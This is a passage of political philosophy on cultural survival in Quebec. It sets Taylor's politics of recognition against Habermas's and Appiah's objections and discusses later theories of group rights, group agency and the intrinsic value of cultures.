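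Taylor sometimes comes close to giving the group interests of its own. He refers to peoples' "desire" for survival and to communities that want to survive. Gagnon (2012), in *Du communautarisme à la neutralité libérale*, reports that in a 1994 reply to Kymlicka, Taylor said that a culture's importance has to be understood by reference to the collectivity and its continuation, and not only to its individual members. Gagnon describes this position as one in which a community may put its "collective interests" first, but the phrase is Gagnon's own. Taylor's remark is compatible with the view that groups have interests, but equally with the view that the continuing collectivity is valuable, or that its members care about it for its own sake. In *The Politics of Recognition* Taylor never argues that a people could be worse off when none of its members are, and he does not say what would make its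 life go well or badly. The more natural reading is that individuals aspire to survival together, and that this survival is a real good.

### From survival to a common language

Critics, including Jürgen Habermas and Kwame Anthony Appiah in the 1994 edition of the essay, soon questioned whether Taylor's position respected the freedom of later members. The Quebec philosopher Dominique Leydet, whose objections Chénier summarises, argued that a culture's benefits to individuals cannot justify prolonging it indefinitely. She argued that a government that fixes some of a culture's features to guarantee its survival may obstruct changes that later members need. She also thought that immigrants would find it hard to join a political project built around the majority's survival. She still supported French as a common public language in Quebec, which she believed even a neutral state could promote.

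Taylor's position moved in this direction after Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, in which he campaigned against independence. The No side won narrowly, and Premier Jacques Parizeau blamed the defeat on money and the ethnic vote. Gagnon describes a two-part article that Taylor published three weeks later in the newspaper *La Presse*. In it, Taylor argued that the model Quebec had followed since the 1960s had failed to integrate its minorities, because it let the founding population set the terms of membership permanently and expected newcomers to accept them. He proposed a "diversity" model in which citizens would keep renegotiating those terms.

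In a 1999 article in *Le Devoir*, Taylor named three elements of Quebec's political identity: an ethic of human rights, equality and democracy; French as the public language; and a certain relationship to the province's history. He expected citizens to go on redefining all three. Chénier reads Taylor as abandoning *survivance* in this article. On this reading, Quebec needs its language laws because people who govern themselves must be able to deliberate together. Chénier welcomes the change but worries that it reduces French to a political instrument, an odd result for a philosopher who has often criticised purely instrumental thinking.

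Scholars disagree about how far Taylor moved. Gagnon calls it a radical turn. He points to the 2008 report of a public commission Taylor chaired with the historian Gérard Bouchard, and to a 2010 book Taylor wrote with the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. Both say that the state should be neutral between citizens' deepest convictions, and Gagnon finds no further appeal to the cultural survival of French-speaking Quebecers after 1995. Because Taylor never fully explained his reasons, Gagnon suspects that the shock of the referendum explains the change better than any theoretical discovery.

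St-Laurent (2021), in *Peut-on vraiment parler d'un « tournant radical » dans la pensée politique*, rejects this account. He argues that Taylor adopted the later Rawls's idea that citizens with different beliefs can support the same political principles for different reasons, without giving up his own older criticisms of liberalism. St-Laurent cites a 1999 essay in which Taylor still says that protecting and promoting Quebec's distinct society must form part of its common identity. He also points out that Taylor never wanted the state to be partial about everything. In 1989 Taylor had already accepted that a liberal state could be neutral between religious believers and unbelievers, though not between patriots and people who reject patriotism.

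Taylor's later writing mostly supports St-Laurent on policy and Gagnon on justification. In *Interculturalism or Multiculturalism?* (2013), Taylor describes Quebec's long-term project as "not only to survive as a francophone society, but to flourish". He says Quebec cannot consider abandoning French after more than 200 years of struggle. Before the 1960s most immigrants to Quebec joined its English-speaking minority, and he thinks Quebecers must work to ensure that newcomers now integrate in French, which is still a policy of creating members. But he also says nationalists greatly exaggerate the threat to the language and cling to restrictive laws when they should worry about the quality of French teaching. In his account, newcomers should have the same say as everyone else in what the society becomes, and the majority's ancestral culture no longer determines this in advance.

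The newer justification gives the girl in Laval a reason to learn French that does not depend on what her ancestors or neighbours want. As a citizen of a province that conducts its public life in French, she will need the language to take part. But an English school that taught French well might meet that need, and a democracy's need for a common language does not explain why that language should be French.

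## Habermas and Appiah on survival and the freedom of members, 1994

Taylor, Appiah and colleagues (1994) published an expanded edition of Taylor's essay as *Multiculturalism*, with two long replies. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote "Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State", which had first appeared with the German translation. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up in Ghana and was then teaching at Harvard, wrote "Identity, Authenticity, Survival". Both asked what happens to the freedom of later members when a government tries to make a culture last. Neither was a procedural liberal of the kind Taylor had criticised, so Taylor could not answer them by repeating that criticism.

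### Habermas on rights and their authors

Habermas (1929–2026) grew up in Nazi Germany and distrusted appeals to national culture for the rest of his life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he wanted citizens to be loyal to the shared principles of a democratic constitution, an attitude he called constitutional patriotism. Still, he didn't argue that the state should leave culture alone.

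Taylor had presented a choice between a liberalism that applies the same individual rights everywhere and one that sometimes lets cultural survival outweigh all but the most basic of them. Habermas thinks this choice is false because it leaves out half of what freedom involves. People need room to pursue their own plans, which he calls private autonomy. They also need to be able to see themselves as having made the laws they obey, which he calls public autonomy. He argues neither is possible without the other. Citizens cannot enjoy equal rights until they have worked out which differences between them the law should take into account, and only the people affected can explain what those differences mean in practice.

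Habermas uses the women's movement as his example. Laws that let women compete for jobs on equal terms made it more obvious that they were not treated equally in fact. Legislators then added special rules on pregnancy, motherhood and divorce, but some of these rules made women riskier to employ and reinforced old ideas about their role. Habermas concludes that women themselves have to argue in public about when equal treatment means the same treatment. He thinks the same is true of cultural minorities. In his view, working out individual rights properly already requires citizens to pay attention to culture, so they don't need to add a separate set of collective rights.

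This still allows a wide range of language policies. Habermas calls a question moral if it concerns what is equally good for everyone, and ethical if it concerns what is good for us, given who we are and how we want to live. He thinks legislators can't avoid ethical questions, because they have to choose an official language and a school curriculum. Even a country with freedom of religion may give its churches a special status, as Germany does. Citizens may therefore write a shared idea of the good into their laws, but they may not privilege one form of life at the expense of others within the same state.

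The same limit would apply inside a more independent Quebec, which Habermas expects to have minorities of its own. For example, the Quebec philosopher Gosselin-Tapp argues that Quebec's goals of strengthening French as its common language and dealing with Indigenous peoples nation to nation are compatible in theory but conflict in practice.

Habermas mentions the school rule when he summarises Taylor but does not apply his own test to it, and the result of applying it is not obvious. Making French the normal language of schooling looks like an ethical choice that a majority may make, and the exceptions give the established English-speaking minority some protection. But the families in the *Gosselin* case belonged to the majority, so Habermas's rule against privileging one form of life over others doesn't settle their complaint. His argument about survival is more relevant to them.

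### Why a state cannot promise survival

Habermas starts from what individuals need. People form their identities among others, using a language and customs that nobody can own privately. A state that wants to protect individuals must therefore protect the settings they grew up in. Habermas thinks this can justify extensive help, including guarantees of status, rights of self-administration, public facilities and subsidies. Indigenous peoples can also appeal to the majority's historical takeover of their country, and he thinks similar arguments support helping the long-suppressed cultures of former slaves.

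Habermas does not make this help depend on how good a culture is. Taylor had asked people to presume that cultures have something important to offer everyone, but Habermas thinks minority rights would have a very weak basis if they needed that presumption. In his view, French speakers can demand equal respect in the setting that formed them whether or not anyone admires their novels.

Habermas says that protecting a form of life is supposed to serve the recognition of its members, and this purpose limits the protection. A way of life normally continues because people who grow up in it find it convincing, take up its traditions and adapt them. A state can make this possible by funding schools or preventing discrimination, but it cannot guarantee the result without taking away the "freedom to say yes or no" that members need to make a heritage their own. Once people are aware of alternatives,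 he thinks, traditions can last only if they stand up to criticism and allow later generations to learn from others or to leave. He says this is true even of the Amish, a religious community whose dispute over schooling reached the United States Supreme Court.

Habermas claims that guaranteeing a culture's survival wrongs its members and defeats its own purpose. He supports the second claim with historical examples. Modernisation crushed many of the ways of life of rural labourers and early factory workers, while nineteenth-century urban culture kept some of its features only by transforming itself. Immigrant communities often revive old customs when they feel pressure to assimilate, but soon develop a way of life that is equally far from assimilation and from tradition. Fundamentalists try to make their world completely stable, but in his view they end up imitating something that has already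 collapsed.

These examples support the view that cultures have to change in order to last. They are weaker evidence that legal protection stops cultures from changing, since industry, not a protective law, destroyed the labourers' way of life. The argument also suits religions better than languages. Believers can lose faith in a doctrine, but young children learn to speak French without weighing it up, and most adults never decide to carry on with it. French could therefore last a long time in Quebec among people who hardly thought about it, as English does in Ohio.

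People who speak two languages have a decision to make when they raise children. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, gives the example of Yiddish newspapers in America, which served the first generation of Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe. The immigrants' children grew up reading English and had no interest in the papers. Heyd points out that even if a person's identity depends on a culture, it does not follow that their descendants' identities do, because those identities have not yet formed.

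Habermas claims that guaranteeing a tradition's survival wrongs its members, because it takes away their power to end the tradition. It would do so even if a government could keep the tradition going forever without spoiling it, so his claim does not depend on any prediction. The objection is serious, but it applies only to a policy that removes this power.

### Cultures and endangered species

Habermas objects to Taylor that cultures are not species, and that administrators should not try to conserve them as if they were. The American political theorist Michael Walzer had already used the comparison in his comment in Taylor and colleagues' book. Walzer thought that treating American minorities as endangered species would mean restricting individual rights far more than Quebec does. Minority groups would need control of public money, at least partly segregated schools, and job quotas that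 encouraged people to register as members. He preferred a neutral state for the United States, partly because immigrants had chosen to take cultural risks when they came, but he did not recommend one everywhere.

Others have used the comparison in favour of preservation. The 2001 Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity, which Heyd discusses, holds that cultural diversity is as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature.

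The comparison between preserving cultures and conserving species fails at the point Habermas cares about most, because people, unlike animals, can judge their own way of life and choose another for their children. Conservationists who breed pandas may treat individual animals badly, but they do not overrule the pandas' opinions about whether the species should continue, since pandas have none. French speakers do have opinions about whether their children should speak French, so a policy of producing another generation with the right characteristics sets aside human judgements.

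Heyd also sees a difference in whose claim is at stake. Few environmentalists would defend a particular panda's right to lead its traditional way of life. They want to save the species, whose claim cannot be reduced to the rights of individual pandas. Liberals who defend cultural rights, by contrast, attribute them to people who can make decisions. This is why Heyd thinks it is hard to justify saving a culture once its members have lost interest in its future, even though nobody counts it against saving pandas that they have never taken an interest in the future of their species.

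Heyd also remarks that cultures could be said to have an interest in continuing, whereas species have none. He makes this remark just after discussing ancestors who wanted their languages and arts to last, and he later bases support for cultural diversity on the rights and interests of past, present or future members. Although the remark on its own seems to grant a culture an interest apart from its members', he never describes how a culture could be worse off when no past, present or future member is.

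The comparison fits some of what Habermas allows. Conservationists breed animals in captivity, but they also protect forests so that animals can breed on their own. Subsidies and self-administration are more like protecting a forest, because they improve a group's chances without deciding what its members will do. Historical responsibility also matters in both cases. Heyd observes that people make special efforts for animals that human greed or cruelty has endangered, such as elephants and buffalo, and he regards this as correcting a wrong more than as serving diversity. The special claims Habermas allows Indigenous peoples have the same basis.

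Such claims depend on why a culture is declining, and Heyd notes that it is often difficult to tell whether a culture has lost its vitality or has given way to outside pressure. In North America, for example, French-speaking families can feel pressure to use English even when nobody is trying to suppress French. A parent who gives in may be rejecting French or merely being realistic.

### Appiah's island and the arranged marriage

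Appiah begins by asking what people want when they want a culture to survive. He imagines Canada trying to settle its constitutional problems by paying a group of unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific, speaking the French of Quebec and keeping up its customs. He says this would not satisfy those who care about *survivance*, because they want the language and practices to pass from one generation to the next among the descendants of the people who have them now.

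The example makes it harder to believe that the goal is only to preserve certain practices, because the island would achieve that, perhaps more reliably than Montreal. Someone who finds the offer absurd cares about a connection between the people living in Quebec today and those who will come after them. One could reply that the islanders would produce only a copy, because a culture's history is part of its value. But this also implies that the value lies in the continuing life of a particular society, not in a set of words and customs that anyone could take up.

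But Appiah's description is too narrow if "descendants" means biological descendants. A girl whose parents moved from Bogotá to Montreal can help French-speaking Quebec survive in a way that the islanders cannot. She learns the language from teachers and neighbours who use it every day, and as an adult she can argue with them about what their society should become. Survival seems to require that members of a society hand its culture on to whoever grows up there.

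Appiah doubts that a society can aim at its culture's survival while respecting the autonomy of later generations. He compares this aim to that of parents who want their children to continue a practice the children resist, such as arranged marriage in some families of Indian origin in Britain. Liberals do not let the parents have their way, because they care about the young women's autonomy. Appiah thinks the same reasoning applies when one generation tries to impose a way of life on the next, and even more when it tries to bind the generations after that.

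The analogy is weaker than it looks. The young woman has her own plans, which her parents want to override, but a five-year-old starting school in Laval has no plans about which language to live in, and her great-grandchildren do not exist yet. In Appiah's example, parents also restrict their daughter and the liberal takes her side, whereas in Quebec the parents object to what the government does. Appiah himself thinks the state should sometimes protect children from their parents, churches and communities, so he cannot assume that parents who want an English school speak for the child. The comparison works better for a sixteen-year-old who wants to finish school in English but can't because of where her parents went to school. Even so, she can move to Toronto two years later, which is easier than leaving a marriage.

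Appiah concedes much of this. He agrees with Taylor that children do not have a finished self inside them that would emerge if adults left them alone. Adults have to use their own values to help children make themselves, because children do not start with any. A liberal state can't teach only respect for fair procedures, since people who learned nothing else might adopt ideas of the good life that are incompatible with liberalism. Public education therefore pursues collective goals, and this is one of Appiah's main reasons for rejecting pure procedural liberalism. He also accepts that a culture can survive without reducing anyone's autonomy, if later generations want to keep it. But it troubles him that adults have some power to create that wish.

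Appiah also worries about what membership demands of people. Identities such as race, religion, sexuality and nationality come with what he calls scripts, stories about how a proper member lives. Despised groups often replace a humiliating script with a proud one. Appiah, who writes as a gay black man, would choose Black Power over *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and gay liberation over the closet. But he would prefer not to have to choose, because a proud script can also become a tyranny for someone who doesn't want to organise his life around his skin colour or his sexuality. He says that requiring people who are "ethnically" francophone to have their children taught in French "steps over a boundary", and that it is in some sense the same boundary crossed by demanding that someone organise his life around his race or sexuality.

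Quebec's law bases its exceptions to French schooling on a family's schooling, not its ethnicity. But a child cannot change her family's history any more than her ancestry, so Appiah has a point. The government could answer this objection by abolishing the exceptions and sending every child to a French school, but that would leave fewer families free to choose, even though the law would be more uniform. His more basic objection must therefore be to the compulsion.

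A language also dictates fairly little about how its speakers live, as the Quiet Revolution showed. Appiah's warning would apply with more force to a school that taught pupils to marry other French speakers or to vote for independence. Taylor's defence of survival does not require such teaching, though a government that wanted to guarantee survival might be tempted to try it.

### What Taylor could say in reply

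Taylor's best answer begins with Appiah's concession that education always forms children. If that wrongs a child, an English school in Montreal does so as much as a French one. Heyd similarly criticises the idea that children have a right to an open future, because some features that upbringing gives people go so deep that there is no earlier self who could complain of having become someone else. That may be too strong a claim about the choice between French and English. Still, the mere fact that a school makes some futures less likely doesn't show that it has wronged its pupils.

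Leaving the choice to families would not make the result neutral either, because it would depend on how many people already speak each language. Every family that switches to English makes French a little less useful to the rest, so French could decline even if most families wanted to keep it, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Kukathas described.

Taylor could also use Habermas's own principle against him. Habermas says that citizens should have the opportunity to grow up within a cultural heritage, and to have their children grow up in it, without suffering discrimination. A mother in 2080 will not have that opportunity if her grandparents' generation let French-speaking society dwindle to a few villages. Although she could reject the culture on her own, she could live in it only if many other people did too. Restricting some parents' choices today might therefore preserve a choice for later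 parents.

Habermas could answer that he offers protection from discrimination and does not guarantee that others will speak a member's language. But that would leave members of a small culture with much less than he seems to intend, since he also says the state must protect the settings in which people form their identities. I think Taylor has the stronger argument, because a right to continue a way of life is of little use if the conditions for it have disappeared.

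However, the reply supports less than Taylor wanted. It gives a government reason to compensate for the pull of English, but not necessarily by closing English schools to French speakers. Better French schools or stronger rules about the language of work might be enough, depending on how many families would switch to English schools if they could. The reply also assumes that somebody in 2080 will want to live in French, since otherwise keeping the option open would benefit no one.

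### Shaping a generation and guaranteeing a result

A government could require French schooling either to shape people or to guarantee that French survives, and its aim becomes clear when the policy starts to fail. Suppose graduates of Quebec's French schools increasingly take jobs in English, marry English speakers and speak English to their children. A government that wanted only to give French a fair chance might improve its schools and then accept what people did. A government that had guaranteed the survival of French would have to require it in colleges, then in more workplaces, and eventually perhaps in conversations at home.

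By this standard, Taylor was not asking for a guarantee. He wanted policies that would assure future generations of French speakers, but he also listed fundamental rights that no such policy could infringe, and a government that respects those rights may fail to secure those generations. In her preface to Taylor and colleagues' book, the political theorist Amy Gutmann describes the demand that worries Appiah as a demand for a political guarantee that a culture will survive through indefinite future generations. Her description fairly captures what Habermas and Appiah reject, but it goes further than Taylor's proposal.

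A government could also guarantee a culture's survival without forbidding anything, if it educated children so thoroughly that leaving became unthinkable. To be free to say no, members therefore need more than legal permission. They must also know something about other ways of living and have the means to take one up. A French school gives its pupils this freedom if it teaches English well, but not if it keeps them ignorant of the language. So the school rule could respect the children's freedom even though it restricts their parents, depending on what the children learn.

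Habermas's idea that citizens should write their own laws suggests a further condition, that people brought up under a survival policy must be able to repeal it. Quebec's legislature can amend the Charter of the French Language, and children who attend French schools because of it can vote when they grow up. Their schooling will have influenced their opinions, but that is true of voters everywhere. If they can hear the case against the law and still keep it, it has become their own in Habermas's sense. A constitutional clause protecting the survival of French that no future majority could repeal would not meet this condition.

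Taylor and his critics are closer on policy than the talk of endangered species suggests. They all accept that the state may pursue some collective goals, that schools inevitably shape children, and that there are limits on what a majority may do. Appiah clearly opposes compulsory French schooling for French speakers. Habermas could support self-government, subsidies, and French as the official language, but it is uncertain whether his position requires him to oppose compulsory French schooling.

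Taylor's later views are closer still to Habermas's. According to Chénier, Habermas wanted immigrants to join a common political culture rather than absorb one group's way of life, and Taylor held a similar position in 1999. Yet Chénier does not think the critics completely discredited Taylor's earlier position, because Taylor drew on moral traditions outside liberalism. That is true, but Taylor would still need to find in those traditions a reason to continue a culture that its own members might be content to lose.

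For Habermas, the state protects a culture for the sake of its members, so if they have had a fair chance to keep it and have let it go, there is nothing left to protect. Taylor, by contrast, treated survival as a goal that could count against what some members want. Neither Habermas nor Appiah shows that survival can't matter in this way. Habermas assumes that protection serves members, and Appiah gives priority to autonomy without asking how much a culture's continuation might be worth. If French-speaking Quebec is valuable for its own sake, the government would have a reason to go on teaching French and paying for French theatre even after most of its citizens had stopped caring, though members' freedom would still limit what it may do.

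## Attempts to show that a culture counts for its own sake, 1977–2025

A culture's survival could matter apart from its members' interests, either because the community that carries the culture has interests of its own or because the culture is valuable for its own sake, as a painting is. Political theorists were urging liberals to accept rights for whole communities before Kymlicka and Taylor published their main works on the subject.

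### Communities as holders of rights

In *The Individual, the State, and Ethnic Communities in Political Theory* (1977), the American political scientist Vernon Van Dyke criticised liberals who denied that ethnic communities could have moral rights. He thought their theory neglected how mixed most countries are. In many countries, groups that differ in race, language or religion make moral claims, which governments sometimes concede. He also pointed to the common view that nations have a right to determine their own future. He returned to the subject in *Collective Entities and Moral Rights* (1982).

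Van Dyke's best example is self-determination. A nation's right to govern itself is not the sum of its citizens' rights to run their own lives, since a tolerant foreign ruler could respect all of those. But it doesn't follow that the nation has a good of its own. Its citizens might hold the right together, as a couple can own a house together, and the practices he describes fit either reading.

In 1991 the Canadian philosopher Michael McDonald made the bolder claim that collective autonomy, like individual autonomy, is "valuable in its own right", and that neither is simply a means to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people form a group for moral purposes when they share an understanding that norms bind them to one another. Such a group needs no constitution or committee, so the French speakers of Manitoba could be one.

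In 1986, McDonald had already applied this kind of thinking to schools. He imagined children of a linguistic minority who would do better individually by assimilating, although their assimilation might end the linguistic community. He suggested that schooling in the minority language might then benefit the community and not the children.

Hartney (1991), in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, asks whether this example is supposed to show that the community has an interest beyond the combined interests of all its members, or only that some members' interests conflict with those of the rest, which nobody disputes.

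McDonald imagines a French-speaking town in Manitoba whose 300 schoolchildren would all earn more after an English education. If they were schooled in English, their parents and grandparents would lose people to talk to, and the shops and the parish would gradually stop using French. If these losses outweigh the children's gains, French schooling serves the residents taken together, though it doesn't serve the children. But these are all gains and losses to individuals. McDonald does not consider a case in which everyone's gains and losses, over all the generations affected, favour English and there is still something to be said for French on the community's behalf. Such a case would be needed to show that the community has an interest of its own.

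People also assume too quickly that a right belongs to those whose interest it serves. Hartney reports that lawyers for the Quebec government argued in a 1982 case about English schools that a right belongs to a group if it exists to serve that group's interest. One of Raz's examples suggests otherwise. Journalists have a right not to reveal their sources largely because the public benefits from what sources tell them, but the right belongs to the journalists.

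Hartney also warns against comparing the end of a group with the death of a person. A group can end because its members die or because they stop belonging to it. If an epidemic kills the last speakers of a language, that is a catastrophe for them, but if a language disappears because its speakers' grandchildren speak English instead, everyone may be alive and well. People call both the "death" of a language, so they can come to view the grandchildren's choice with some of the horror they feel at the epidemic.

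None of these replies depends on value individualism. Hartney does rely on it for his general conclusion that groups can have no moral rights, and anyone who thinks groups matter in themselves will reject that premise. The Quebec philosopher Michel Seymour argued in *Collective rights in multination states* (2004) that liberals must abandon ethical individualism to make room for a politics of recognition, and that Kymlicka had failed to reconcile the two. In *Individual and Collective Rights* (2025), he complained that individualism works like a religious principle in the arguments of Raz and others. He prefers Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*, which treats peoples as corporate bodies.

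Seymour is right that one cannot refute a view by assuming its opposite. Still, someone who attributes interests to a people has to say what makes things go well or badly for it. Rawls's peoples have governments, which can at least state aims and pursue them. This answer fits Quebec better than it fits the French speakers of Manitoba, who have no government of their own.

### Rights held together and rights held by one entity

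Raz shows how much a liberal can grant to groups without claiming that they have a good separate from their members' good. On his account, a collective right exists when human interests justify a duty, people have those interests in a public good as members of a group, and no single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

A public radio station in French could meet these conditions if 50,000 people wanted one. Anyone in range can listen without using up the signal for others.

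The political theorist Peter Jones, who wrote the Stanford entry, had drawn the same contrast between "their" rights and "its" rights in 1999. In his view, people can hold a right jointly even if they share only the interest behind it. If traffic makes a city dangerous, its pedestrians might together have a right to safe walkways, even though they are not a people. Likewise, a joint right to French-language radio does not require a French-speaking nation with a life of its own.

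In *Group rights and shared interests*, Preda questions whether many weak interests can add up to a right when none is strong enough alone. Sharing an interest does not make it weightier. People who share an interest are like an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, which makes it louder but produces nothing new. A government might still have a duty to satisfy 50,000 weak interests because doing so would do more good. But in that case, she argues, the duty comes first and the right adds nothing, whereas Raz wanted rights to explain duties. She concludes that a genuine group right must rest on an interest of the group as a whole.

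Her argument does not show that any group has such an interest. A liberal could accept all of it, stop talking about group rights, and still support the radio station because many people want to listen to it.

Jones's contrast matters more when the good is survival over many generations. If members hold a right jointly, then strictly speaking a different set of people holds it each time someone is born or dies. Jones thinks this may make little practical difference as long as the members' interests stay reasonably continuous, but defenders of survival worry that they won't. The French speakers of 2026 can hold a joint right to French-language institutions, and so can those of 2100 if they still want them. If they don't, nobody holds the right. A nation that held the right as a single entity could keep it even if its members no longer wanted those institutions.

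People spoke of Poland as one continuing nation during the more than a century when it had no state. But Jones observes that whether a group has an existence beyond its members depends partly on how people see it. Hartney raises a further difficulty in a footnote about the corporation sole, an English legal device that treats the successive holders of an office as one legal person. One could call them a collectivity spread out over time, but they never act together, and earlier holders can influence later ones but not the reverse. The generations of a culture are less cut off from each other because they overlap, but the Québécois of 1800 and those of 2100 will still never decide anything together.

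### Councils, states and speakers of a language

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact account of when a group counts as something in its own right. They treat a group as an agent if it forms beliefs and desires, acts on them, and keeps them reasonably consistent. List explains in *Group agency and social ontology* that good social science often has to ascribe such attitudes to groups as well as to individuals. Churches, companies and states can meet the test. Everything such a group thinks depends on what its members think and how they combine their views, so it needs no mysterious group mind.

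A standard puzzle about voting shows why a group's judgments can still differ from its members'. Suppose three members of a band council, which governs a First Nation community in Canada, are deciding whether to open a school that teaches in their ancestral language. They agree that they should open it if and only if enough families want it and the council can pay for it.

| | Enough families want it | The council can pay | Open the school |
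|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The three majority views conflict, even though each councillor's own views are consistent. If the council adopted all three, it would hold that there was enough demand and enough money for the school and still refuse to open it. It therefore needs a procedure, such as voting on the two reasons and letting the decision follow from them. Under that rule it opens the school, even though two of the three councillors think it should not. The council has made a real decision, but nobody could work it out by asking what most councillors thought of the school.

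The Quebec government meets the test in the same way, through its legislature, cabinet and courts, but the speakers of a language do not. If a poll found the same pattern of answers among speakers of the council's ancestral language, the majorities would be inconsistent, but nobody would have to do anything about it, because the speakers as such have no common decision to make. They have opinions about their language, and many of them may feel strongly bound together, as McDonald requires, but they have no way of turning these opinions into a judgment of the whole group. Preda reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about ethnic and linguistic groups in general.

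Electing a council would give a community an agent, but that agent would not be the culture. Ireland has had its own state since 1922, and the state has prospered while most of its citizens use English in daily life. Yiddish had millions of speakers and a rich literature without ever having a state. A band council that did all its business in English after the last speaker of the ancestral language died would still be the same council. So even if organised groups have interests in their own survival, those interests need not include the survival of a language or way of life.

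In *Two Views of Collective Rights* (1991), Leslie Green drew a related contrast between the rights of collective agents and rights to collective goods. He accepted both, but thought that only rights to collective goods could serve the political purposes people expect collective rights to serve, and then only in part.

Being an agent is also different from having a welfare. An agent has goals, and one might say that achieving them is good for it, but goals alone don't give it an interest in continuing to exist. A committee that a bankrupt company sets up to sell its assets, for example, achieves its goal by making itself unnecessary, and it would be odd to pity it when it closes on schedule.

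List and Pettit base personhood on the ability to take on obligations and hold others to theirs, rather than on group welfare. A company uses this ability when it signs a contract. List and Pettit think group persons should have some rights, but fewer than human beings have. As value individualists, they would grant only rights that benefit individuals, inside or outside the group. Briggs's *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) treats these limited group rights as their main normative conclusion.

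Keith Graham gives the strongest reply on behalf of groups. He denies that a group needs feelings to flourish, and in *The moral significance of collective entities* (2001) he argues that a group's purpose may make moral concern for it appropriate. A lifeboat service that loses its boats seems to have suffered a real setback, whatever its volunteers feel, but we would hardly say the same for a gang that lost its weapons. The lifeboat service's loss matters morally mostly because of what the service does for people at sea. Graham also counts something as a collective only if it can act in a way that no individual could, so his account suits a band council better than the speakers of a language.

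The legal theorist Dwight Newman attributes interests to a wider range of groups. He thinks cultural groups and hockey teams alike can have an interest in whatever makes the group itself do better, and that this interest is not reducible to the interests of their members. But under his "service principle", a group may make demands of its members only if doing so serves their interests. The French-speaking parents in the *Gosselin* case could therefore accept that Quebec's French-speaking community has an interest in their children and still ask how the school rule serves them as members. Newman would allow the government to answer that their interests as members outweigh their other interests, but not that the nation matters more than they do.

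The arguments for group interests make a reasonable case that organised groups can form judgments and hold rights of their own. They don't show that a culture is such a group, or that its survival could benefit the culture itself if it benefited no one else.

### Value without a beneficiary

In 2012, Jovanović avoided the problem of agency by starting from the value of groups. He ascribes independent value to nations and to ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, which exist before any law recognises them, but not to companies and trade unions. He thus leaves out the groups that most clearly act and decide, which makes his list almost the reverse of List and Pettit's. Newman, reviewing Jovanović, argues that collective rights do not need such a strong theory of value, and that insisting on one could make those rights harder to entrench in practice.

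The Dutch philosopher Albert Musschenga made a more direct case for cultures in 1998. Dutch governments had supported ethnic minorities' efforts to keep their distinctive cultures, but had begun to see this as an obstacle to integration. Musschenga asked whether the cultures' intrinsic value could still be a reason to preserve them. According to Heyd, he thinks cultures enrich human life through qualities such as beauty, simplicity and uniqueness, which they keep even when they lose ground to other cultures. He concluded that the dominant group in the Netherlands should preserve minority cultures that differ clearly from its own and have considerable intrinsic value.

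This conclusion is unusual in placing the duty on the majority rather than on the minority's own members, and in covering only some cultures. A government that followed it would have to decide which immigrant communities were distinctive and valuable enough to qualify. Habermas wanted to spare minorities this sort of examination.

Réaume defends a more modest kind of value. She regards a language as a shared achievement that its speakers have made over generations and still make whenever they use it. Its speakers take part in something they value for itself as well as for its usefulness, much as members of an orchestra value playing together. This explains why a perfect translation device would not compensate a community for losing its language. But a value individualist can accept this account, because it describes a good in the lives of speakers. Réaume does not use it to argue that languages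 must last. *Recognition and Cultural Membership* cites her 1991 essay on the constitutional protection of language, subtitled "Survival or Security?", as a sustained critique of arguments for survival.

To show that a culture has final value, one needs a case in which nobody benefits from it. Environmental philosophers have tried to construct such cases for species. Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, in *The ethics of species extinctions* (2023), recount a thought experiment that Richard Sylvan published in 1973, in which the last person on earth painlessly destroys every plant and animal within reach. No human being will ever miss them, yet Sylvan thought the act was plainly wrong. If he was right, living things matter apart from their use to people. Joel Feinberg resisted such conclusions the following year, holding that a species has no interests and so no right to exist, and that our duty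 to protect it is a duty to future human beings.

Some conservationists have acted on Sylvan's view. J. Baird Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995) describes the biologist Phil Pister, who worked to save tiny desert fishes that would never provide food or sport. Pister thought the fishes had intrinsic value, and struggled to explain this to colleagues who asked what good they were. One species could live in water several times saltier than the sea, so its kidneys might conceivably have helped medical research, but that was not why he wanted to save it.

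Sylvan's test is hard to apply to a living culture. One can imagine whales without people, but without people all that remains of a way of life is its books, buildings and recordings. If the last person on earth burned every book in French, many of us would feel that something had gone wrong, but that would be evidence about the value of the books, not of the living culture. A better test would compare two worlds in which people are equally happy, free and fond of the way they live, but the first has a single culture and the second has a thousand. Many people would prefer the second. But they may be imagining themselves as visitors to it, in which case they are still thinking of a benefit to someone.

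### Each culture, or the variety of cultures

The comparison between one culture and a thousand also leaves it unclear whether the value lies in each culture or in their variety. If it lies in their variety, no particular culture has a claim to survive. Suppose French-speaking Quebec slowly became English-speaking while a new language and way of life developed in northern Australia. The number of cultures would be the same, and a defender of variety would have little to regret, provided the new culture was as different from its neighbours as Quebec's had been.

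Heyd adds that nobody can measure variety without first deciding which differences matter. One supermarket may sell more kinds of soup while another sells more brands of fewer kinds, and neither has more variety in any absolute sense. Likewise, a world of fifty languages and one religion could be more or less varied than a world of one language and fifty religions, depending on which differences count. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, note that philosophers have mostly discussed the value of diversity among species and among social groups, and offer three thought experiments to clarify intuitions about diversity of every kind. The legal scholar Michael Livermore suggests that variety in people's experiences makes a world better. This could justify protecting a threatened way of life even if doing so somewhat reduced well-being. It would give less reason to protect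 both of two neighbouring cultures whose members had much the same experiences in different languages.

If each culture has value, its loss is a loss even when another takes its place, though philosophers can disagree about how serious a loss it is. Haksar thinks that nobody may replace an end in itself with something else, even to do more good, but that only a being with its own consciousness is an end in itself. On his view, it would be wrong to kill one person to make room for a happier one, but people may let an old way of life give way to a better one. Anyone who argues that a culture should survive because it is valuable for its own sake must therefore also show that it is irreplaceable.

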